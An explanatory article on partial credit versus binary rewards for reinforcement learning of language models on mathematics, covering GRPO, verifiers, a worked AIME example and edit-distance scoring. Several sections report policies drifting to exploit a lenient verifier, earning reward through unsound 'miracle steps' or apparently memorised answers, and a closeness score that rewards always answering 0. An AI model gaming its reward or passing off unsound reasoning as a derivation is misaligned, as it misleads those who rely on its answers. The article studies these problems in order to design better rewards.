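# Partial credit for mathematical solutions in reinforcement learning

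## How does a language model learn mathematics from a score?

In training language models on mathematics, partial credit means giving a partly correct solution a score between zero and full marks. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Models first learn by imitating existing text. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is a binary reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Schoolteachers and olympiad juries give partial credit, and some researchers argue that developers should do the same when training models.

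The binary reward is crude but surprisingly effective, and any case for partial credit has to take that into account. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero whose reward depended only on the final answer and on following a required format, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

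### Sampling and checking

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For each problem, the policy makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, which together form a group. Each rollout consists of a chain of thought, meaning the written reasoning, followed by a final answer. Rollouts differ because the policy draws its tokens at random, so one may factor an expression where another tries small numbers. Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method explained below, used 64 rollouts per question, and R1-Zero used 16. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,668 training runs on small models, used 8.

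A verifier then turns each rollout into a reward. For mathematics, the verifier is usually an ordinary program that checks only the final answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, divides this check into three operations: extract the text that holds the answer, normalise it, and compare it with the reference answer. Extraction is easier if the policy always puts its answer in the same place, which is why DeepSeek's engineers required a format such as a box around it. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a program that takes the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it with the Math-Verify library, and accepts it if the resulting string equals the reference. If the strings differ, the program uses the library's own check, since two different strings can represent the same number, as 1/2 and 0.5 do.

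Small decisions in such a program change what earns the reward. Xin gave four widely used verifiers rewrites of correct answers, each mathematically identical to the original, and the verifiers accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of them. A full stop or a line break after the answer could be enough for a rejection. One verifier allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000 and therefore accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000. Singh and colleagues tried a lenient verifier that took the last number in the text whenever it found no box, and their policies gradually stopped boxing answers. A strict verifier removed the drift without lowering accuracy. (A short whole number, like the answer to the problem below, is about as easy a case as a verifier ever meets.)

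### From a score to the probability of a token

A reward means little until one knows how hard the problem was. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, points out that 0.6 may be an excellent score on a hard theorem and a poor one on easy arithmetic. An older training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this with a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network and used the group instead. The result is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each rollout with the others for the same problem and assigns it an advantage:

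A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the standard deviation measures the spread of rewards in the group. A positive advantage means the rollout did better than its group's average. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

GRPO gives this one number to every token of the rollout. What happens next is simple enough to write in a line, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, does for the whole family of such methods:

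Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(token | problem and preceding tokens)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and π is the probability that the policy gave to the token it wrote. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction of parameter change that makes this token more likely in this context. Multiplying the gradient by A moves the parameters in that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative.

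In a toy example with only two possible tokens, the policy writes the one to which it gave a probability of 30%. A single step of size 0.1 on the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities raises that probability to about 33% if A = +1 and lowers it to about 27% if A = −1. If the policy had been 99% sure of the token, the same step would have moved the probability by only a few thousandths of a percentage point. So most of the change falls on places in the solution where the policy might well have written something else.

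In a real model, all tokens share the same parameters, so each update is a compromise among thousands of these pushes on token probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* also adds two limits. The first removes any further gain in the training objective from moving a token's probability too far from its value at the time of sampling. The second penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Each update is small, but training uses many of them. R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million attempted solutions.

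GRPO assigns credit coarsely, because it gives every token in a solution the same A regardless of what the token contributed. *FIPO* (2026), a paper on an alternative to GRPO, notes that PPO instead produces a separate signal for each token. Singh and colleagues describe a typical problem case, in which a solution sets up the problem correctly but makes a mistake in its last step, and the good steps take the same penalty as the bad one. The standard defence is that a useful step should appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, so over enough samples the increases in its probability outweigh the decreases. Long solutions can require a lot of samples for this to work.

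### Two separate choices

Complaints about the right-or-wrong reward often run together two things that a designer can change independently.

Rewards for mathematical solutions differ in how many levels a score can take and how much text it covers. A binary reward has two levels, while a graded reward can take values in between. An outcome reward is one score for the whole rollout, and a process reward is a score for each step. All four combinations exist, although people tend to take "outcome reward" to mean "binary" and "partial credit" to mean "step by step". R1-Zero's accuracy reward was binary and covered the whole solution. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, also gave one score per solution, but a graded one. In their method, a model grades the entire argument using a marking scheme (most papers say "rubric")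 written for that problem. A checker that labels each step correct or incorrect gives a binary process reward. Singh and colleagues tested a graded process reward, which credits each segment of a solution with the change it makes to the policy's estimated chance of reaching the right answer.

The term "fine-grained" is ambiguous. Mang and colleagues use it for their single mark. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, use it for marks attached to steps, and their main objection to earlier work with marking schemes is that it combines everything into a single mark.

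GRPO's formula for A accepts any number as r, and *DeepSeekMath* already included a version for step scores. That version normalises all the step scores in a group together, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Tokens in the same rollout can therefore have different advantages.

### One problem, four solutions

The task in Problem 3 of the 1999 AIME is to find the sum of all positive integers n for which n² − 19n + 99 is a perfect square. The answer is 38, the sum of 1, 9, 10 and 18 (Art of Problem Solving, *1999 AIME Problems/Problem 3*). Suppose a policy samples a group of four rollouts.

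**Solution A** sets the expression equal to m², multiplies by 4 and completes the square, which gives (2n − 19)² + 35 = 4m². Rearranged, this is a difference of two squares:

(2m + 2n − 19)(2m − 2n + 19) = 35

The two factors add up to 4m, so both are positive, and the only possible pairs are (1, 35), (5, 7), (7, 5) and (35, 1). The first factor minus the second is 4n − 38, which must therefore be −34, −2, 2 or 34. So n is 1, 9, 10 or 18, and the sum of these values is 38. Random Math, a website with worked competition problems, has the same argument.

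**Solution B** is identical through the factoring step, but then lists only the pairs with the larger factor first, (35, 1) and (7, 5). It finds n = 18 and n = 10 and answers 28.

**Solution C** contains almost no algebra. It checks each n from 1 to 9 and finds perfect squares at n = 1 (81) and n = 9 (9). It then notes that n and 19 − n always give the same value, adds 18 and 10 to the list, and gives the answer 38, but it does not rule out a larger n.

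**Solution D** rests on the false claim that n² − 19n + 99 can be a perfect square only if its discriminant is zero. (That is the condition for the expression to be the square of another polynomial, which would make it a perfect square for every n.) The discriminant is 19² − 4 · 99 = −35, so by this reasoning no n qualifies and the answer is 0.

A marking scheme might have 7 marks: 2 for completing the square, 2 for factoring, 2 for listing every case the factoring produces (1 for listing half of them), and 1 for the correct sum.

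| Solution | Answer | Marks out of 7 | Binary reward | Advantage, binary | Advantage, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 1 | +1 | +1.31 |
| B | 28 | 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5 | 0 | −1 | +0.61 |
| C | 38 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | +1 | −0.79 |
| D | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.14 |

The binary rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every advantage is 1 or −1. The marks have a mean of 3.25 and a standard deviation of about 2.86. Both standard deviations divide by the number of rollouts, as Xie and colleagues write it; dividing by one less would shrink the graded advantages but keep their signs. Rescaling the marks to run from 0 to 1 would not change the advantages, because the top and bottom of the formula would shrink by the same factor.

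Switching from the binary reward to the graded reward reverses the direction of the update for B and C, but not for A and D. Under the binary reward, the update makes B's algebra less likely and C's trial and error more likely. Under the graded reward, it does the reverse.

The graded mark has a drawback even for B. It applies to the whole solution, so it raises the probability of every token in B, including the ones that end the list of cases two pairs too early. It reinforces solution A's complete list about twice as strongly, which should keep the policy biased towards complete lists. But only a process reward could raise the probability of B's factoring and lower that of its short list in the same update.

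Whether C deserves such a low mark is disputed. Mang and colleagues would probably approve of it. They manually studied solutions that reached correct answers by unsound reasoning and sorted the faults into six kinds, one of which, with 21 instances, was inferring a general rule from a few tested cases. They worry that a reward for the final answer reinforces such shortcuts just as much as sound derivations. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*, are more neutral. They note that a correct answer with flawed steps is a false positive only if the designer meant the reward to reflect valid reasoning, and that designers usually mean it to reflect the final answer. The AIME would give C full credit. DeepSeek's engineers left the reasoning alone partly because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what a model can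 discover.

The scheme also gives C a low mark for reasons that have little to do with rigour. It follows the factoring route, so a solution by any other route earns nothing before the final mark. C is also closer to a proof than 1 out of 7 suggests. It needed only one more line, showing that for every n above 18 the expression lies strictly between the consecutive squares (n − 10)² and (n − 9)² and so can't be a square. A marker who gave C credit for the symmetry and the four correct values might reasonably settle on 3 or 4, or a generous 5. With the other three marks unchanged, C's advantage is negative for any mark below 4, zero at 4 and positive above it.

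## What does a right-or-wrong reward fail to see?

Critics of the binary reward complain that it wastes every group in which all the rollouts get the same score, punishes good steps and rewards bad ones, and accepts unsound solutions that happen to reach the right answer. The evidence for these complaints varies a lot in strength, and fixing the wasted groups may do nothing about the unsound solutions, though people often treat all three as one argument for partial credit.

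### Groups that teach nothing

Under GRPO the policy learns nothing from a unanimous group, one whose rollouts all receive the same reward. How often such groups turn up depends on how hard the problem is for the policy. Let p be the chance that a single rollout is right and G the number of rollouts. The policy samples them independently, so all G are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a unanimous group is therefore

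p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.05 and G = 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. So about two times out of three, the policy writes eight solutions and learns nothing from them. The same holds for a problem it solves 95% of the time. At p = 0.5, the chance is below 1%. Larger groups also reduce it. At p = 0.05, it falls to 44% with 16 rollouts and below 4% with 64.

Real collections of problems produce more unanimous groups than this suggests. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt 37,970 competition-style problems eight times each. It failed every time on 34.3% of them and succeeded every time on 17.1%, so about half the groups were unanimous before training began. During ordinary training, the policy's success rate was 39%. If it had that success rate on every problem, only 2% of groups of eight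 would be unanimous. The actual share was 48%, because so many problems had success rates near 0 or 1. For the same reason, larger groups reduced the unanimous share only slowly, from 62% with 4 rollouts to 31% with 32.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *EP-GRPO*, from the log of a GRPO run on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per group. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced unanimous groups, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. They take the rise as a sign that the problem doesn't go away as a model trains. But the rise could also reflect progress, because their count includes groups that are all right as well as groups that are all wrong, and an improving policy will produce more that are all right. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes this growth in all-right groups.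 When the policy has already mastered a problem, an all-right group wastes computing time, but the policy doesn't miss anything it could have learned from that problem.

The all-wrong groups are more worrying. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and found that over 35% of problems ended with no correct rollout. They also tracked a stronger and a weaker variant of GRPO through training, and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems at each checkpoint and the variant's test score relative to the better of the two. This correlation doesn't show that all-wrong groups harm training, because a policy that is better at mathematics will fail completely on fewer training problems and also do better on the test, even if the all-wrong groups did no harm.

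In Koyluoglu's study, which was closer to an experiment, a method for picking problems likely to give mixed results removed between 55% and 96% of the unanimous groups, depending on the training set-up. Average accuracy rose by 0.64 percentage points. Across ten set-ups, the share removed had no correlation with the gain in accuracy (r ≈ 0.00), although with so few set-ups the 95% interval is wide (−0.63 to +0.63). The waste is therefore large, but it is mostly wasted computing time, and removing more unanimous groups doesn't reliably produce a better model.

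Graded rewards break these ties. Suppose a weaker policy had answered the AIME problem with solution B twice and solution D twice. All four answers are wrong, so the binary reward gives each an advantage of zero. The graded marks are 5, 5, 0 and 0, which give each B an advantage of +1 and each D an advantage of −1. Koyluoglu studied a task of writing financial research reports, where a model scored each report by the share of listed criteria it met. In only 1.1% of groups did every report get the same score.

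### Good steps punished, bad steps rewarded

Xie and colleagues split 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B into steps and had another language model judge each step. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct (1,622 of 3,252). In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong (350 of 1,928), and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. The binary reward penalises the 1,622 correct steps and reinforces the 350 wrong ones.

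Yu and colleagues made a similar count on 500 MATH problems, using a judge that couldn't see whether the final answer was right. They found that 51.5% of the steps in failed solutions were correct and 6.6% of the steps in successful ones were wrong. The two counts are similar for failed solutions but differ almost threefold for successful ones, perhaps because the problems, policies and judges were all different. Averages also hide how much solutions vary. As Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *CAPO*, one wrong answer may follow from mostly wrong reasoning and another from reasoning with only a few bad steps, but the binary reward scores them the same.

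A model judged the steps in both counts, and its judgments may not be fully reliable. In 18 of the 1,000 solutions, it found every step correct even though the final answer was wrong. Correct steps can't lead to a wrong answer unless something is missing. Some of the 18 may resemble solution B, where every equation is true but two pairs are left out. In others, the judge probably missed a mistake.

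A bigger difficulty is that a correct step may not be useful. Solution D correctly computes the discriminant of n² − 19n + 99 as −35, but the step is part of an approach that can't succeed, so an update that makes it less likely improves the policy. The judge in the 1,000-solution study also assessed each step given the steps before it, so a valid deduction from an earlier mistake may have counted as correct. The 49.9% is therefore probably well above the share of steps that deserved credit.

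The usual reply, that useful steps come out ahead over enough samples, can be made exact, as *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows. Let p₀ be the policy's chance of success before it writes anything, and pₜ its chance once it has written the first t tokens. Each token moves this chance up or down. After the last token, T, the chance is either 1 or 0, which is the same as the reward R. Add up all the movements and the intermediate values cancel:

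R − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1})

The left side is the reward minus the average reward for that problem. This is GRPO's advantage before dividing by the standard deviation, except that GRPO has to estimate p₀ from the group. So every token receives the same number, the total progress over the whole solution.

Suppose the policy solves the AIME problem half the time, and 80% of the time once it has reached the factored equation. In solution B, the algebra up to the factoring raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, and the short list of cases lowers it from 0.8 to 0. The total change is −0.5, and every step in B receives that penalty, including the good algebra. But across all rollouts that reach the same factored equation, 80% receive +0.5 and 20% receive −0.5. The average is +0.3, which equals the progress made by the algebra.

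On average, then, the binary reward credits steps correctly, and the complaint about punished steps is really about noise. That noise can be large compared with the average credit. If a step raises the chance of success from 5% to 7%, its average credit is +0.02, but the credit in single rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.26. The average needs about 650 rollouts through that step to reach twice its standard error. No policy writes the same step 650 times, so training has to rely on similar steps in other problems, and how well that works is an empirical question.

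The reply is also limited because "progress" here means a better chance of reaching the right answer by any route, including a lucky guess. According to *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, a derivation that steadily narrows down the possible answers makes repeated gains, while brute-force trial makes much weaker ones unless a guess happens to land near a solution.

### Unsound solutions that pass

Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a binary reward. To find out what lucky or careless successes look like, they had four annotators examine solutions in which the model reached the correct final answer. The annotators sorted the faults in the false positives, the solutions with unsound reasoning, into six kinds. A single solution can contain several.

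| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "Cancelling" the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
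| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are much worse than others. A teacher might take one mark off for failing to check that x isn't 0 and give no marks for the cancelled 6s. A verifier that sorted solutions into sound and unsound would treat the two alike, so it would be as coarse in its own way as one that checks only the answer.

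Miracle steps are the strangest of the six, since the correct value appears without any derivation. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model could reach the answer without the reasoning, and tested this by making it write only a final answer. The correct answer was among the model's 64 most probable answers for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive.

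Mang and colleagues think that the model memorised many of these answers from its original training text. They argue that the problems are too hard to solve at sight, since the model got under 20% of the competition-level ones right even with full reasoning, and that AIME answers are hard to guess because there are a thousand possibilities. Sixty-four blind guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. But finding the answer in a list of 64 doesn't show that the model knew it. For a problem whose answer is 809, the list also contained 807, 808 and 810, which looks as much like good estimation as memorisation. They call the link to memorisation correlational. The distinction makes little difference to the reward, since a remembered answer and a well-estimated one both earn a 1 without the derivation.

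False positives can badly inflate a score. In 1,024 attempts at each problem of the 2024 AIME, the same binary-trained model found the right answer at least once for about 58% of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, accepted at least one of the model's solutions as sound for only 26.7% of the problems.

Stronger models also produced false positives, although the best-known figures need careful handling. Mang and colleagues gave 32 questions to four leading models of 2025 and counted how many of their correct answers rested on unsound reasoning:

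| Model | Unsound among correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 (48%) |

The 32 questions were atypical. The small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and its reasoning was unsound every time it did. A shortcut is easier to find than a proof on these questions, so the percentages show that capable models also took shortcuts, but not how often they did so on ordinary problems.

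### How much information is in one mark?

A more abstract argument for partial credit counts bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the binary reward for one rollout carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and only 0.29 bits at p = 0.05, where failure was nearly certain anyway. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes written feedback on single steps, states the general limit: a reward can't carry more information about the correct reasoning than H, its own entropy. For a binary reward this means 1 bit at most, however long the solution. The essay *bits per sample* draws the contrast with learning by imitation, where every token provides a signal. On pass-or-fail tasks that take over a million tokens, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's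 *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the yield at less than one bit per million tokens.

A mark out of 7 has eight levels, so it could carry up to 3 bits. The additional bits help only if higher marks go to solutions that are closer to being right. Random marks would also carry bits, but none about mathematics, and GRPO would still train on them. Suppose a grader arbitrarily gives 0.10 to four of eight equally bad solutions and 0.12 to the other four. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for four wrong and four right answers.

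It isn't clear that the number of bits in the reward limits training. R1-Zero's accuracy reward supplied at most one bit per rollout, or roughly two-thirds of a megabyte over all of training, yet the model made large gains on the AIME. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this puzzle. Its writer had at first accepted the information argument, then found it hard to explain why such training kept succeeding.

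Part of the explanation may be that the policy has already learned most of the skills by imitation, and choosing among skills takes much less information than building them. Koyluoglu's results are consistent with this. After training on binary rewards, the model solved about 36 of 500 test problems for the first time, but two runs with identical settings differed by about 32 such problems, so most of these new solutions were due to chance. The gains came mainly from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve.

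### Repairs that keep the binary reward

Anyone who proposes partial credit has to compare it with the best binary-reward training available, and several groups have improved on plain GRPO while keeping the reward binary.

The best-known fix is to discard the unanimous groups. In the dynamic sampling of *DAPO*, the training program keeps drawing problems and sampling rollouts until it has a full batch of groups that each contain both right and wrong answers. This raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the paper's five changes to GRPO, though it was added last, so the gain measures its effect on top of the other four. The discarded rollouts still have to be generated. In Koyluoglu's comparison, dynamic sampling reached 42.5% on the test problems against 40.2% for ordinary GRPO, but generated 2.1 times as many rollouts. *DAPO* argues that the extra rollouts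 needn't slow training much, because the longest solutions in a batch usually determine how long generation takes.

Discarding also changes which problems the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that hard problems are the most likely to produce all-wrong groups and drop out, which leaves a narrow band of medium difficulty. It proposes sampling more rollouts for the harder problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that dynamic sampling makes training concentrate on avoiding observed mistakes instead of strengthening rare successes. On a hard problem, a right rollout is almost always in a mixed group, whereas most wrong ones are in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. Discarding those groups raises the average penalty for a wrong rollout (by a factor of about 3.3 at p = 0.05 and G = 8) but barely changes the average boost for a right one. However, the advantages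 within each surviving group still add up to zero, so the update as a whole is less lopsided than the objection suggests.

Predicting which problems will produce mixed groups before generating any solutions takes less compute. Koyluoglu's method sorts problems into classes by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. It then keeps an estimate of how much the rewards vary in each class and draws mostly from the classes where they vary most. With binary rewards the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at p = 0.5, so in practice the method chooses problems of medium difficulty. It raised the best accuracy across all training set-ups from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% before training. Training needed no additional rollouts, although the initial sorting took about 304,000.

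*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or MaxRL, keeps the same problems and changes their weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise p. MaxRL approximates the maximisation of log p, whose gradient is the gradient of p divided by p, and this makes improvements on hard problems count for more. In the limit of very large groups, a problem with p = 0.05 weighs ten times as much as one with p = 0.5, compared with about 2.3 times under GRPO. In the program, the change amounts to dividing by the group's mean reward where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For groups of eight, the advantages come out as follows:

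| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO: right / wrong rollout | MaxRL: right / wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +7 / −1 |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.14 / −1 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

With two Qwen3 models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, and during training it produced at least one correct rollout for more problems. MaxRL can't simply be combined with partial credit, since its derivation assumes a binary reward.

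Dynamic sampling, difficulty selection and MaxRL address only the problem of wasted groups. Each still gives the same number to every token in a rollout, so good steps in failed solutions are treated no better than before. Each also rewards any solution the verifier accepts, even if the reasoning is unsound. A stronger emphasis on rare successes could even make this second problem worse. If 1% of rollouts on a hard problem derive the answer and another 2% reach it by luck, two-thirds of the rewarded solutions are unsound, and MaxRL gives its largest advantages to these rollouts. Mang and colleagues' 32 questions are an extreme case, since the small model's reasoning was unsound every time it got the right answer.

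None of the three repairs helps when p = 0, because every group is then unanimous, whatever its size G. Dynamic sampling discards the problem, difficulty selection avoids it, and MaxRL's advantages are zero. Zhang, Han and colleagues obtain a non-zero update from such a group by treating 0 successes in 8 as an estimated success rate of 10%, which gives every wrong rollout the same negative advantage. The update trains the policy against all the solutions it sampled but gives it no information about what would be better.

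When every rollout in a group fails, a useful signal has to come from something other than the verdict on the answer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *I-SDPO*, take it from a known solution. A copy of the policy reads the correct solution, and the policy learns to match the token probabilities that the copy assigns to the failed attempts. This raised average accuracy on science questions from 56.7% with GRPO to 70.3%, but it requires a correct solution for each problem. A graded reward instead requires that the failed attempts differ in quality and that the grader can detect the difference. It provides a signal when two attempts get a B and two get a D, but when all four get a D it provides no more signal than the binary reward.

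## How can a wrong final answer earn part of the marks?

The simplest graded reward comes from a program that checks only the final answer, as a binary verifier does, but also measures how far a wrong answer is from the right one. For a formula, the distance can be the number of changes needed to turn one expression into the other; for a number, the numerical gap; and for an answer with several parts, the share that is wrong. Such programs take little compute and always give the same answer the same score. Their scores are useful as training rewards only if closer answers usually come from better reasoning.

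### Counting the edits between two formulas

The best-known score for formulas comes from physics. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, collected 500 original problems, from high-school to olympiad level, each with a single symbolic expression as its answer. To give partial credit they devised the Expression Edit Distance (EED) score. The program computes it in five steps:

1. It takes the expression from the last box in the response and removes formatting commands from its LaTeX, the markup in which models write formulas.
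2. It converts the expression into an object in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and simplifies both this and the reference answer. To speed this up, it assumes that every variable is positive.
3. It tests whether the two are equal, using algebra and numerical checks. If they are, the score is 100.
4. If not, it represents each expression as a tree whose nodes are operations, functions, variables and numbers. It then finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of nodes that turns the reference tree into the response's tree.
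5. It divides that number by the number of nodes in the reference tree, which gives the relative distance r.

The score is then

- 100 if the expressions match,
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6,
- 0 if r is larger.

If any step fails, for example because the program can't parse the LaTeX, the score is 0.

Suppose the right answer is 2L sin ωt and the response is 2L sin 2ωt. The reference tree has seven nodes. A multiplication joins 2, L and a sine, and a second multiplication inside the sine joins ω and t. The response's tree has one more node, an extra 2 under the second multiplication. One insertion in a seven-node tree gives r = 1/7, or about 0.14, and a score of about 46.

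A wrong answer therefore always scores below 60, however small the slip. The same slip also takes off more points in a short formula than in a long one. One edit takes off 14 points here but would take off only 5 with a 20-node reference. When the reference is a single number, as in the AIME problem, any wrong answer has r = 1 and scores 0. EED gives solution B's answer of 28 and solution D's answer of 0 the same score, so on such problems it is just a binary reward.

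Qiu and colleagues added a discount for missing terms. A physical formula is often a sum of parts with separate meanings. An electric potential, for instance, may have one term for an external field, one for a charge and one for a dipole. Someone who forgets the dipole has arguably made one mistake, but deleting its term node by node could take ten edits. The program can therefore insert or delete a whole subtree of x nodes at a cost of

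min(x, 0.6(x − 5) + 5)

The first five nodes each add 1 to the penalty, and each further node adds 0.6. If the reference has 30 nodes and the response lacks a ten-node term, this discount lowers the penalty from 10 to 8 and raises the score from about 27 to 33. Removing the discount did not significantly change the ranking of models.

Otherwise every node counts the same, which the paper lists as a limitation. A wrong coefficient lowers the score as much as a wrong exponent, although the wrong exponent may leave an expression for a force without the dimensions of a force.

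### Equations, intervals and answers in several parts

EED handles only single expressions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CMPhysBench*, needed more for their 520 questions on condensed matter physics, the physics of solids and liquids. Their Scalable Expression Edit Distance (SEED) first puts each kind of answer into a comparable form:

| Answer | How SEED compares it with the reference |
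|---|---|
| Expression | By the edit distance between the two trees |
| Equation | Moves all terms to one side, then compares the trees |
| Tuple | Scores each component against the one in the same position, then averages |
| Interval | Compares the ends, including whether each is open or closed |
| Number | Converts units, reads scientific notation and allows for rounding |

SEED's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human experts' ratings, higher than EED, a language-model judge or the other two methods compared. This is good evidence that SEED interprets answers correctly, but weaker evidence that it assigns partial credit well, because a score can correlate well with expert ratings just by separating right answers from wrong ones.

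Averaging over components is the most natural form of partial credit, since each part is either right or wrong. It can't be used for the AIME problem, because the required answer is only the sum of the values of n. If the required answer were the four values, solution B would have two of them and could earn half marks.

The score would depend on how the lists are compared. A comparison by position would match B's 10 and 18 with the reference's 1 and 9, and give B nothing. Counting how many of the four reference values appear anywhere in the list avoids this, but gives full marks to a list of every number from 1 to 100. A better measure is the Jaccard index, the number of values the two lists share divided by the number of distinct values across both. It gives B 2/4 and the list of a hundred numbers 4/100.

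Solution C would still get full marks, because its list is complete. Partial credit for final answers only distinguishes between wrong answers, so it doesn't lower the score of a right answer with unsound or incomplete reasoning.

### Numerical closeness

When the answer is a number, the obvious measure is how close the response came. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, used this as a training reward. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to imitate a larger one, mainly on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. If a is the right answer and â the response, their closeness score is

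p = 1 / (1 + |â − a| / max(|a|, 1))

The score p is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the relative error grows. A response without a readable number scores 0. A wrong rollout earns a reward of 0.10 × p, while a correct one earns between 0.30 and 0.45, depending on how well the group's answers agree. A wrong rollout therefore earns at most a third of the reward for a correct one.

For the AIME problem, solution B's answer of 28 has p = 0.79 and solution D's answer of 0 has p = 0.50. B rightly scores higher, but D's score is odd. If the correct answer has an absolute value of at least 1, an answer of 0 is off by exactly 100% and has p = 0.50. A policy that wrote 0 for every such problem would collect half of the available closeness credit.

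According to Jha and Kumar, partial credit raised the share of rollouts with a nonzero reward from about 49% to about 55%. (The abstract gives the starting figure as 38%.) They count a wrong answer as nonzero only if p is above 0.1, which was true of about 12% of wrong rollouts. That share is surprisingly small, since even an answer almost ten times too large passes the threshold. Most wrong rollouts must have been very far off or have lacked a readable number, perhaps because training cut them off at 192 tokens.

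Removing partial credit lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 66.3%, the largest loss from removing any single component. It is unclear how much of this loss is due to partial credit itself, because the losses from removing each component separately add up to 18.5 points, while removing all of them together lowers accuracy by only 6.7. Jha and Kumar interpret this as components helping one another. The 3.5-point loss therefore measures the effect of removing partial credit from a system they had tuned with it in place, not the gain from adding it to a plain one.

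A grader can also give full marks to any answer close enough to the right one. Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMent*, tested models that run experiments in a physics simulator, and counted a number within about 5% of the right one as fully correct because small errors build up over a long series of measurements. That tolerance is sensible for a coefficient of friction, but on the AIME problem it would accept the wrong answer 37.

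### What EED adds when comparing models

EED and SEED were designed to compare models rather than train them. A comparison averages scores over hundreds of problems, so many individual scores can be wrong without much harm, as long as the errors don't favour one model. Training with GRPO instead requires the score to correctly rank a handful of attempts at the same problem.

The evidence for EED is about comparing models. Qiu and colleagues scored 19 models with both EED and plain accuracy and got nearly the same ranking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an EED score of 49.5 and an accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 70.4 and 61.9% for physics students at Peking University. They mainly argue that EED needs fewer problems. They divided the standard deviation of each model's average score by that average and found that this relative uncertainty was much smaller for EED. By their calculation,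 EED improves sample efficiency by 204%, so 500 problems scored with EED give about the same precision as 1,500 scored right or wrong.

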